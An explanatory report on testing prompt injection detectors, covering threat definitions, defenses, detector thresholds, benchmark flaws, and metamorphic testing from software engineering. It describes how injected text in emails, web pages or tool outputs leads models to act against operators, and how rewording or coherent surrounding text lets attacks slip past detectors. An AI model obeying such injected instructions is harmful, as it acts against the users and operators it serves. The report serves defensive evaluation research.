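# Mutation and Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses

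## Prompt injection and the defenses under test

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. An attacker places text where the model will take it in, such as an email, a web page or a chat message, and the model treats that text as an instruction, against the wishes of the software's operator or user. One common defense is a detector, a classifier that scores each incoming text for how likely it is to contain an injection and flags text that scores above a threshold. Researchers usually test detectors on fixed lists of attacks. In mutation and metamorphic testing, the tester instead changes each attack in a way that should not alter the correct verdict, then checks whether the detector still reaches that verdict.

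OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that classifies injections by how attackers construct them, cites flaws in two commercial products. The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed data without the victim clicking anything, and the one in GitHub Copilot let attackers run code remotely.

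### What counts as an injection

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input, called its context, as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt s holds the operator's standing instructions, the user message u holds the current request, and the data segments d hold everything else the software supplies, such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

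An attacker adds a text x to u or to one of the segments in d. The attack succeeds if the model's response R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the system prompt or of what the user wanted. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same x can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The attacker therefore looks for the x that maximises a probability:

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true]

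JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether the response meets the objective.

The attack works because the three parts reach the model as one sequence. Separators mark where the system prompt ends and the data begins, but untrusted text can imitate trusted text, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. Vendors rank the system prompt above the user message and give tool outputs no authority. This ranking describes how the model should behave, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

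In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and writes x into u. For example, a customer might message a support chatbot to make it reveal its confidential system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who writes x into something that ends up in d. For example, while planning a user's trip, an agent (a language model that calls tools to carry out tasks) might fetch a hotel review that contains an instruction to send money.

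A detector usually receives a direct injection as a prompt of its own, while an indirect injection sits inside a longer document that is otherwise harmless. Biswas (2026) insists in *Confidently Wrong* that scoring an injected instruction without its host document does not measure how well a detector catches indirect injections.

A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, though the two overlap. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse, while an injection overrides the instructions of an operator or user. Damianakis and Psounis give examples that are only one or the other. Making a translation tool write program code is only an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

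### Three families of defense

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort defenses by where they intervene in an agent's work.

Prompt-level defenses leave the untrusted text in place and restructure the prompt around it, so that the model can better tell instructions from data. Microsoft's Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text with delimiters or transforms it in a recognisable way. Filter-based defenses, such as the small classifier PIGuard, screen the text first and drop or flag whatever looks like an injection. System-level defenses limit what the agent can do. CaMeL splits the agent into a planner and an executor so that text from the outside environment cannot contaminate the plan. Such a defense can work without recognising the injection, but it requires a clear specification of what the agent should do.

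Other surveys group defenses differently. *LongPIBench* (2026) uses only two groups, prevention and detection. Wang and colleagues distinguish defenses at the level of text, model and execution, which puts methods that retrain the model in a separate group. Of the 41 defense papers they collected, 11 describe filters that work on text.

Filters are well suited to tests that change the wording of an attack. A filter returns a verdict on a text, so a tester can submit the original and the changed version and compare the two verdicts directly. Spotlighting and CaMeL return no verdict, so the tester has to run a whole agent and observe whether it carries out the injected action, which introduces randomness. Ma and colleagues also observe that filters and prompt-level defenses both act on the surface form of the data, which rewording changes.

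Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defense to adopt because they require no change to the agent or the model. They are also fast. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured a mean of 44 milliseconds per text for one small detector, compared with 3.9 seconds for a large language model used as a judge over a network connection.

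### How a detector works in use

The application first chooses which text to screen. In an agent, it typically screens each tool output before adding it to the context. The detector then converts the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments, and it can process only a limited number at once. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a limit of 512 tokens, and its documentation, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel.

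The classifier then computes one number for "benign" and one for "attack", here z₀ and z₁. A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

The application treats p as the estimated probability that the text is an attack and compares it with a threshold t. If p is at least t, the detector flags the text, and the application either drops it or stops the task and asks a person. If p is below t, the text passes to the model. Some systems add a middle band of scores for which a slower, more capable reviewer makes the decision.

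The threshold is set outside the classifier. Many detectors come with a default of 0.5. Biswas instead ran each detector on benign prompts and set t at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that about 1% of such prompts would trigger a false alarm. *PVDetector* (2026) also aimed for at most 1%, using 100 benign queries, where 1% is a single query. A threshold set on so few texts could easily miss its target on the next few thousand.

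### Three released detectors

In 2024, the security company Protect AI released ProtectAI-v2, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa language model fine-tuned to label text as benign (0) or injection (1). According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector is meant only for English text, does not cover jailbreaks, and can raise false alarms on system prompts. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, it detected 99.74% of the injections and classified 95.25% of all prompts correctly.

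Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their parameter counts. Unlike ProtectAI-v2, it is meant to detect both injections and jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that both detectors miss counts as a failure only for Prompt Guard 2. Meta labels text "malicious" only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. On a private set of English jailbreaks, Meta reported that the larger version caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign texts. Meta acknowledges in the same documentation that attackers may develop ways around the detector.

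In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to fix over-defense, their term for detectors flagging harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. An earlier version, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), gives the details under the detector's former name. They wrote NotInject, a set of 339 benign sentences containing such trigger words, and found that the open-source detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

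To remedy this, they first searched for the biased words by feeding every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the classifier they had trained. A lone token cannot be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of those tokens and added the texts to the training data.

### The rates, and what the threshold does to them

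A detector's false-negative rate is the share of attacks it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign texts it flags. The attack success rate describes the whole system and is the share of attempted injections that the target model or agent carries out.

This example uses an invented detector and an invented test set of 200 attacks and 1,000 benign texts. It varies only the detector's threshold, so the classifier and its scores stay the same.

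| Threshold | Attacks missed (of 200) | False-negative rate | Benign texts flagged (of 1,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 3% | 240 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 35% | 10 | 1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 70 false alarms but lets 50 more attacks through. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 stops 14 more attacks but adds 160 false alarms. A false-negative rate is therefore of little use without the corresponding false-positive rate.

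The attack success rate depends on the target as well. If the application drops everything that the detector flags, an injection succeeds only when it gets past the detector and the model then carries it out:

attack success rate = false-negative rate × share of missed attacks that the model carries out

Suppose the model in this example carries out half of the attacks that reach it. The attack success rate is then 5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 17.5% at 0.9. If the model ignored every injection, the rate would fall to zero even though the detector had not improved. However, the attacks that detectors miss often do succeed. Biswas ran injections against two open language models and found that the detectors had missed most of the ones that worked.

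False alarms accumulate over a task. If an agent calls four tools, the detector checks four outputs. With the hypothetical false-positive rate of 8% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. Liu measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, travel, messaging and office software. At its default threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. This is why many researchers fix the false-positive rate at 1% before they count the attacks that a detector catches.

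That condition can be hard to meet. PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of the same harmless outputs, including a one-line confirmation of a password change, which it scored at 1.00. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of benign outputs, it caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Released detectors also differ widely in how they balance false alarms against missed attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI-v2 flagged 4.2% of benign texts and caught only 8% of indirect injections, while a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged 82.4% of benign texts.

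These rates all describe attacks as worded in a test set, and an attacker has no reason to keep that wording. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector scores a known attack at 0.95 and a paraphrase making the same request at 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags only the known attack. If the test set contains only the known attack, the detector succeeds at either threshold, and the result doesn't show whether it would also flag a reworded version.

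## What a score on a fixed benchmark shows

A fixed benchmark is a published set of attacks and benign texts that stays the same whichever defense researchers test. It is mainly useful for comparing defenses. If two detectors score the same texts at the same false-positive rate, and one catches 90% of the attacks while the other catches 70%, the difference comes from the detectors, not the test. Liu, Jia and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) because previous work consisted of case studies. They ran 5 attacks against 10 defenses, using 10 language models and 7 tasks, and released their platform so others could test new attacks and defenses.

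Results on a fixed benchmark are also repeatable. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, comes with checksums, short codes that change if anyone edits the files, so readers can confirm that two published scores refer to the same texts. Testing also takes little time and effort, because people label the texts once and later tests reuse the labels. Lan and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per text for one small detector, which would score 2,000 texts in about a minute and a half at that speed.

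Public datasets also limit the researcher's influence on the result. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives this as a reason for using them, since researchers who write their own test cases may build in assumptions about how attackers word their attacks. Rewording existing attacks for a test carries the same risk.

### From a high score to robustness

A developer usually wants to know how many attacks a detector will catch in use. A score of 99% on a benchmark supports the conclusion that it will catch nearly all of them only if five things are true:

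1. The detector did not see the test texts, or near-copies of them, in training.
2. It flags attacks because they contain injections, and not because of something else they have in common.
3. The labels are correct.
4. The attacks and benign texts resemble those that the application will receive, and the threshold suits them.
5. If the detector flags an attack in one wording, it also flags it in others.

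Published tests have found exceptions to all five.

### Whether the test texts are new to the detector

Attack collections contain many near-copies because people share attacks and make small changes to them. If a researcher splits such a collection at random, some test texts will have a near-copy in the training data. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a layered injection filter, grouped prompts that overlapped by at least 80%, found 21,807 groups among 25,000 prompts, and assigned each whole group to either training or testing. PIDS-Bench likewise kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a source text in the same split. This grouping matters for mutation testing because a detector trained on a seed would have an unfair advantage on its mutants.

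Overlap between separate datasets is harder to spot. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes an audit that checked 14 datasets in two ways. The first measured the proportion of test prompts that shared any 13-word sequence with the training texts, which catches copying. The second compared numerical representations of meaning, which can also catch paraphrases.

Neither measure covers the data used to pretrain a detector's underlying language model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a base language model, given one problem from a test set, wrote out the next four in order, including a typo. That paper studied general benchmarks, but *Gate AI* (2026) says that public injection datasets are almost certainly in pretraining data too. It is unclear how much this raises detectors' scores, since a model can be trained on an attack's text without learning that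 it is labelled as an attack.

### Whether the detector recognises the injection itself

A test set without copies of training texts can still be too easy if it comes from the same sources as the training data. To measure this effect, *When Benchmarks Lie* combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text.

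The probes were tested in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the texts from all datasets and splits them into fifths, and each fifth is used once to test a probe trained on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all datasets except one and tests it on that one, repeating this for each dataset. Two very similar datasets were merged for this second test, which left 17.

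The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one public injection dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. On InjecAgent, a set of injected tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks without training on that dataset, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

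One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign texts, so identifying which of these datasets a text came from also gives its label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. These one-sided datasets do not explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with benign texts.

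The author then looked for dataset shortcuts, features that help a classifier only because of which datasets are in its training data. A method called a sparse autoencoder broke the activations down into features that ideally each correspond to one concept. For each feature j, the author compared its weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight after leaving out dataset i, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, and took the lowest ratio:

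rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight to half or less. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Removing the Llama shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The author therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and the evidence for the gap itself is firmer.

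In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts by giving defenses harmless texts that resemble attacks in one respect (position, trigger words or topic). To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model gave no usable answer. They compared ordinary models with versions retrained with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to resist injections. On one set of questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while ordinary Llama 3 failed on 0.5% and 4%.

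This may partly be StruQ working as intended, because StruQ trains a model to favour the instruction field over data fields, and the Llama prompts put the second question in a separate field marked as input. But the Mistral prompts had no such field, and a model with SecAlign still failed to answer 90% of the second questions with these prompts, compared with 1% of the first.

For trigger words, Li and colleagues ran five detectors on 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, each containing three words common in attacks. Their abstract attributes an increase in false alarms of up to 50% to a single trigger word, but that figure comes from comparing these prompts with different benign datasets. A cleaner comparison removes the trigger words from the same prompts:

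| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAI-v2's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's, but only about a fifth of Lakera Guard's. A detector that reacts to these words will do well on any benchmark whose attacks contain many of them.

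The evidence that topic matters is weaker. The retrained models did worse on exam questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar subjects. But three of the four averages for those models match the averages from the two-question prompts, so position could explain the drop instead.

A benchmark can also accidentally give detectors a shortcut. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each simulated application, such as a single bank account for every theft. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that a detector may learn to spot that account instead of the injection.

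### Whether the labels are right

BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark, tests indirect injection by placing instructions inside emails, tables and code. Biswas first ran released detectors on the full set of attacks and found that the attacks and the benign documents received about the same scores. Many of the attacks turned out to be ordinary task instructions, such as a request to recommend a book. Biswas argues that low scores are correct for these instructions, so counting them as misses makes a detector look worse than it is.

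Biswas therefore kept only seven categories, in two groups. Harmful injections insert scams or misinformation. Hijacks change the form of the model's answer without adding harmful content, for example by making the model reply in emoji.

Whether the original labels are wrong depends on the definition of an injection. If a stranger hides a request for book recommendations in an email, and the model obeys it against the user's wishes, that is a prompt injection by the usual definition. Under Meta's narrower rule, which requires an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, the same text could be benign. The distinction is also hard to apply consistently. Biswas mentions translating a response as an example of a benign instruction, but keeps BIPIA's translation category among the hijacks. So two detectors can get different scores on BIPIA because their developers defined injection differently.

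### Whether the attacks resemble those in use

Biswas also tested what happens when a detector meets a new kind of attack with its old threshold. The benign prompts behind each detector's 1% threshold came from a Deepset dataset of direct injections. Biswas froze that threshold and applied it to what the paper calls five shifts, although one is the original Deepset data and another, NotInject, contains no attacks. The false-negative rates on the other four sets were:

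| Detector | Direct injections (Deepset) | Harmful injections in documents | Hijacks in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks and 69% of hijacks, so a developer who tested it on only one type would get a very different estimate depending on which they chose. Some of these estimates are rough because the sets are small. The 22% estimate, based on 60 harmful injections, has a confidence interval from 12% to 33%.

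The detectors missed more than half of the Deepset attacks, so new kinds of attack are only part of the problem. ProtectAI-v2 caught 45% of the Deepset attacks, compared with 99.74% of the injections in Protect AI's own evaluation, even though Biswas used a threshold of 0.028, which flags at least as many texts as the default of 0.5.

ProtectAI-v2 also raised more false alarms on BIPIA, flagging 40% of the benign documents there but only 1% of the benign Deepset prompts. When Biswas reset the thresholds to bring the false alarm rate on BIPIA back to 1%, the three detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the hijacks. The detectors could not separate attacks from benign texts on those documents well enough for any threshold to help. Even this reset favored the detectors, because a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the texts that the application will receive. Liu raises the same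 objection to choosing a threshold on the benign texts used for the evaluation.

These failures were hard to spot from the detectors' scores. Biswas measured severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, which means the missed attacks were scored as almost certainly benign. It was high partly because the thresholds were low. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack scores below 0.004, so severity must exceed 0.996. But the missed attacks also scored well below most of the thresholds, at 0.001 to 0.007 on average. A system that sends borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore send few of these attacks.

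*When Benchmarks Lie* also reports weak results on indirect attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of them, Meta's general safety classifier Llama Guard caught 27%, and a Llama model used as a judge caught 7%. BIPIA supplied more than half of the indirect attacks, so some of the misses may be the harmless instructions that Biswas removed. The judge's result depended heavily on its prompt. In a smaller test with four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks, but the prompt that reached 93% also flagged 19% of benign texts.

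The application and the attacker's goal matter too. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, varied three parts of a test:

- **Application:** 7 standard laboratory tasks, such as spam detection, or 30 real system prompts from OpenAI's custom chatbots.
- **Injected task:** 86 tasks that model providers' usage policies allow, or 99 that they forbid.
- **Attack instruction:** 5 simple phrasings that tell the model to switch tasks, or 16 complex ones, mostly taken from jailbreaks.

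This gave eight settings and 143,745 queries per full set of combinations. Averaged over three language models, the attack success rate was 62.3% for real applications with allowed tasks and simple phrasings, and 4.7% for laboratory tasks with forbidden tasks and complex phrasings. Real applications were easier to attack because many are open-ended, so an extra request looks like something the user might have asked. An extra request is less likely to fit in with a spam detector that can only answer "spam" or "not spam". Attacks on the newer GPT-5-mini followed the same pattern, succeeding 28.3% of the time on real applications and 6.6% on laboratory tasks.

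These figures measure whether models obey injections, so they provide little direct evidence about detectors. Cui and colleagues also tested one detector, InjecGuard, the earlier version of PIGuard. It missed 19.3% of the attacks overall. For most of the attack instructions it caught nearly every attack, but for four of them it missed more than 70%, so its score would have been almost perfect on a benchmark that left those four out.

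Many benchmarks leave out realistic goals. According to *PIArena* (2026), they often use injected tasks unrelated to the document, such as a geography question. Real attackers have more specific aims. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) considers injections that stay close to what the user wanted, for example by changing one important fact in an otherwise correct answer. Testing a defense with many phrasings of an unrelated request does not show whether it would stop such an attack.

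### Leakage, narrow attack types and sensitivity to wording

A detector may do well on one benchmark and badly elsewhere for one or more of three reasons. Its training data may have included the test texts or near-copies (leakage), which would make the first score too high. The benchmark may have left out some of the goals or delivery methods that attackers use. The detector may also be sensitive to wording, so that it catches an attack as written but misses the same attack in other words.

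Keeping near-copies of training examples out of the test set addresses leakage but adds no new kinds of attack. Collecting attacks with new goals broadens a benchmark, but if each goal appears in only one wording, the benchmark still cannot show whether other wordings get through.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not separate these problems, because an unseen dataset may differ from the training data in its attackers' goals, phrasing and formatting, and any of these could lower the score. Biswas's comparison between jailbreaks and hijacks has the same limitation. To find out whether wording matters, a tester has to keep the attack the same and change only the text that expresses or surrounds it.

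Biswas tested how the surrounding text affects detection. The detector ProtectAI-v2 gave a set of harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside documents. To check whether length explained the drop, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 with coherent text and 0.600 with padding. The instructions were identical, so differences in attack type cannot explain the result. In a separate experiment, Biswas had a language model reword the attacks, and the detectors missed more of them.

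Mutation directly tests sensitivity to wording, because the tester compares the detector's verdicts on a seed and its mutant. It does not fill gaps in the benchmark that supplied the seeds. If no seed tries to change a fact in a summary, rewording the seeds will not produce an attack that does. If a harmless instruction is mislabelled as an attack, its mutants will be mislabelled too. Leakage can also affect the comparison, since a detector that memorised a seed may catch it and miss the mutant.

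## Metamorphic relations and the test oracle problem

A tester who compares a detector's verdicts on a seed and its mutant needs a rule for how the verdicts should relate. Software testing researchers developed such rules for programs whose correct output nobody knows.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program involves running it on an input and checking whether the output is correct. The means of checking is called the test oracle. It can be a list of expected answers, a formal specification, an older version of the program or a person's judgment. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

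Some programs have no practical oracle. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if people wrote it to find an answer they didn't already know. For example, a tester could confirm that a route planner found the shortest route through a large network by comparing it with every other route, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether an output is correct. It limits automated testing in particular, because a computer can generate millions of inputs but can detect only crashes without an oracle. A person can check only a small fraction of the outputs. An early solution was to have a second team write the same program independently and compare the two outputs, which means building everything twice.

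### The 1998 report

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) began *Metamorphic Testing* by objecting that testers usually set aside a test that reveals no error. They proposed using such a test to design the next one, on the assumption that the program still contains an error that the first input missed.

One of its examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The faulty version skips an element whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in position 6. The tester then searches for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither.

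The same approach works when no oracle exists. If every road in a network runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to b equals the shortest distance from b to a. In the report's example, a faulty route planner gives a distance of 34 for one trip. The tester can expose the error by running the trip in reverse, without knowing the correct distance.

Programmers had checked numerical software against identities before 1998. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) credits the 1998 report with extending the idea to any type of relation, including inequalities. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results.

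A very simple relation can find real faults. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field's first twenty years, describes a test of two widely used C compilers, GCC and LLVM. The testers took a program, deleted the statements that a particular input never reached, and compiled both versions. The two versions should behave identically on that input, and comparing them revealed more than 100 faults in the compilers.

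### A worked example

Segura and colleagues explain the method with a program that computes sines. For an input of 12 (in radians), it returns −0.5365. Few people could say whether that is correct, but a mathematical identity holds for every x:

sin(π − x) = sin x

The tester therefore also runs the program on π − 12, which is about −8.8584. If the program is correct, it returns the same value, apart from small rounding differences.

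Suppose the programmer mistakenly treated the input as degrees. The program would return 0.2079 for 12 and −0.1540 for −8.8584. Because these outputs differ, the tester knows the program is wrong without knowing the correct sine of either number.

### Definition and steps

A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the function f that a program is supposed to compute, and it links at least two inputs with their outputs. In the 2018 review, Chen and colleagues write it as:

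R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2

X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs, so R contains the combinations of n inputs and n outputs that the property allows. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from f, so every correct program has it. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, which is also a necessary property, but it isn't a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one input.

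Some of the n inputs are seeds, and the tester constructs the others, the mutants, from them. Most relations can be split into an input part and an output part:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For the sine program, the input part of the relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output part is f(x₁) = f(x₂). Not every relation splits this way. If the shortest route from a to b passes through c, the distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b. The tester learns which places lie on the route only from the program's first output, so that output helps determine the next inputs.

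Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, describe four steps:

1. Identify a relation that every correct program must satisfy.
2. Choose seeds by any ordinary method and run the program on them.
3. Construct mutants from the seeds according to the relation, and run the program on those.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

The first step usually needs a person who understands the task, but a computer can do most of the rest. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, sees this as the method's main economic advantage, since one relation can check millions of pairs without any labelled answers. Fu and colleagues propose adequacy criteria for deciding how many relations and seeds a thorough test needs.

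### The relation for a detector

Let D(x) be 1 if a detector flags the text x and 0 if it doesn't. For a seed x and a mutant x′, the relation is:

x and x′ carry the same injected request ⇒ D(x) = 1 and D(x′) = 1

If two texts carry the same injected request, the detector should flag both. This relation is one-sided because it applies only to attacks and only one verdict satisfies it.

A common alternative for text classifiers is invariance, D(x) = D(x′), which requires only that the verdict stay the same. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". Invariance needs no ground-truth labels and also works for benign texts.

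The two relations disagree when the detector misses both texts. The table shows this with invented results for 100 attacks and one mutant of each:

| Seed | Mutant | Pairs | Detector should flag both | Verdict should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 80 | Holds | Holds |
| Flagged | Missed | 12 | Violation | Violation |
| Missed | Flagged | 3 | Violation | Violation |
| Missed | Missed | 5 | Violation | Holds |

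The one-sided relation gives 20 violations and invariance gives 15. A detector that never flagged anything would always violate the one-sided relation but would never violate invariance. A detector that flagged everything would satisfy both, so the tester still has to measure false alarms on benign texts.

Some researchers use invariance even when they have labels. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), every seed has a label, but the test is a search for mutants that change the model's prediction. A model therefore fails if it gets the seed wrong and the mutant right, and passes if it makes the same mistake on both.

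Other relations require the output to change. *METAMON* (2025), which looks for mismatches between a program's behaviour and its documentation, reverses a check in a software test, for example from "assert true" to "assert false". If one version passes, the other must fail. Terragni mentions a relation for language models that extract facts from text. Swapping the two names in a sentence about who employs whom should reverse the extracted relationship.

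The equivalent for a detector would be to delete the injected request from a document and expect the verdict to change from "attack" to "benign". A detector that flags everything would fail this test.

### What a violation proves

If a relation is necessary, a violation proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Suppose a sine program ignores minus signs in its input. It correctly returns −0.5366 for 12 but wrongly returns 0.5366 for −8.8584. A tester who doesn't know the correct values sees only that the two outputs differ.

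In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues point out that not knowing which output is wrong matters little to a tester who only wants to know whether a fault exists, but much more to a programmer who has to fix it. Checking further relations can help identify the wrong output. If one input is involved in several violations and the inputs paired with it satisfy their other relations, its output is the most likely to be wrong. But this is only a guess, and it can lead the programmer to trust a wrong output.

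A pair that satisfies the relation proves less, because both outputs may be wrong in the same way. A sine program that always reverses the sign returns 0.5366 for both 12 and −8.8584. It satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x for every input, as well as two other relations from the review, sin(−x) = −sin x and sin(x + 2π) = sin x. Checking one known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, would expose the fault.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. A necessary metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete but usually not sound.

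Using several different relations narrows the gap. The 2018 review cites an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six relations found at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. Those were conventional programs, for which testers can derive many separate relations from the specification. The number of independent relations a detector has is much less clear.

### When the relation does not hold

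The relations discussed so far have been correct. In practice, a tester may choose a relation that doesn't hold for some inputs, and a violation on those inputs isn't evidence of a fault in the program. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with a simple calculator that adds, subtracts and multiplies two whole numbers. The calculator had no faults, so every violation came from a relation that didn't hold for the inputs.

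They ran it on 100 random pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 and tested four relations. Under one, adding the same constant to both numbers should leave the result unchanged. That relation held for every subtraction and failed for every addition. A tester would quickly notice that mistake.

Relations that fail only occasionally are harder to recognise. Under another relation, multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. For addition, this failed 1% of the time, only for 0 + 0. For multiplication, it failed 11% of the time, whenever either number was 0. For subtraction, whether it held depended on the order of the numbers. With a constant of 3, 5 − 2 becomes 15 − 6 and the result rises from 3 to 9, but 2 − 5 becomes 6 − 15 and the result falls from −3 to −9.

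To find such exceptions automatically, Duque-Torres and colleagues recorded every input and whether it violated each relation. They then used association rule mining, which searches data for conditions that regularly occur together. They found, for example, that the multiplication-by-a-constant relation always failed for subtraction when the first number was smaller. However, their final list includes contradictory rules, one that equal numbers violate this relation and another that they satisfy it. Equal numbers violate it, because their difference stays at 0.

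The method can describe where a relation fails, but a person still has to decide why. If a relation fails on every input and the tester has checked for obvious faults, Duque-Torres and colleagues assume that the relation doesn't apply. But a badly broken program could also violate the relation on every input. Their experiment used a calculator with no faults, so it couldn't show whether the method would distinguish the two cases.

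Exceptions are harder to list for language than for arithmetic. Terragni reports on a project that ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, which *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes in full. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real failures. False alarms can arise when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, or when two different answers are both acceptable. For example, if rewording removes the injected request, the mutant is harmless and a detector is right to let it through.

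A relation may also describe what users expect rather than what the program's algorithm guarantees. The 2018 review gives the example of k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies an item by the most similar items in its training data. Users expected that the order of the class labels wouldn't affect the result. Tests found violations even though the code was correct, because the algorithm itself doesn't have this property.

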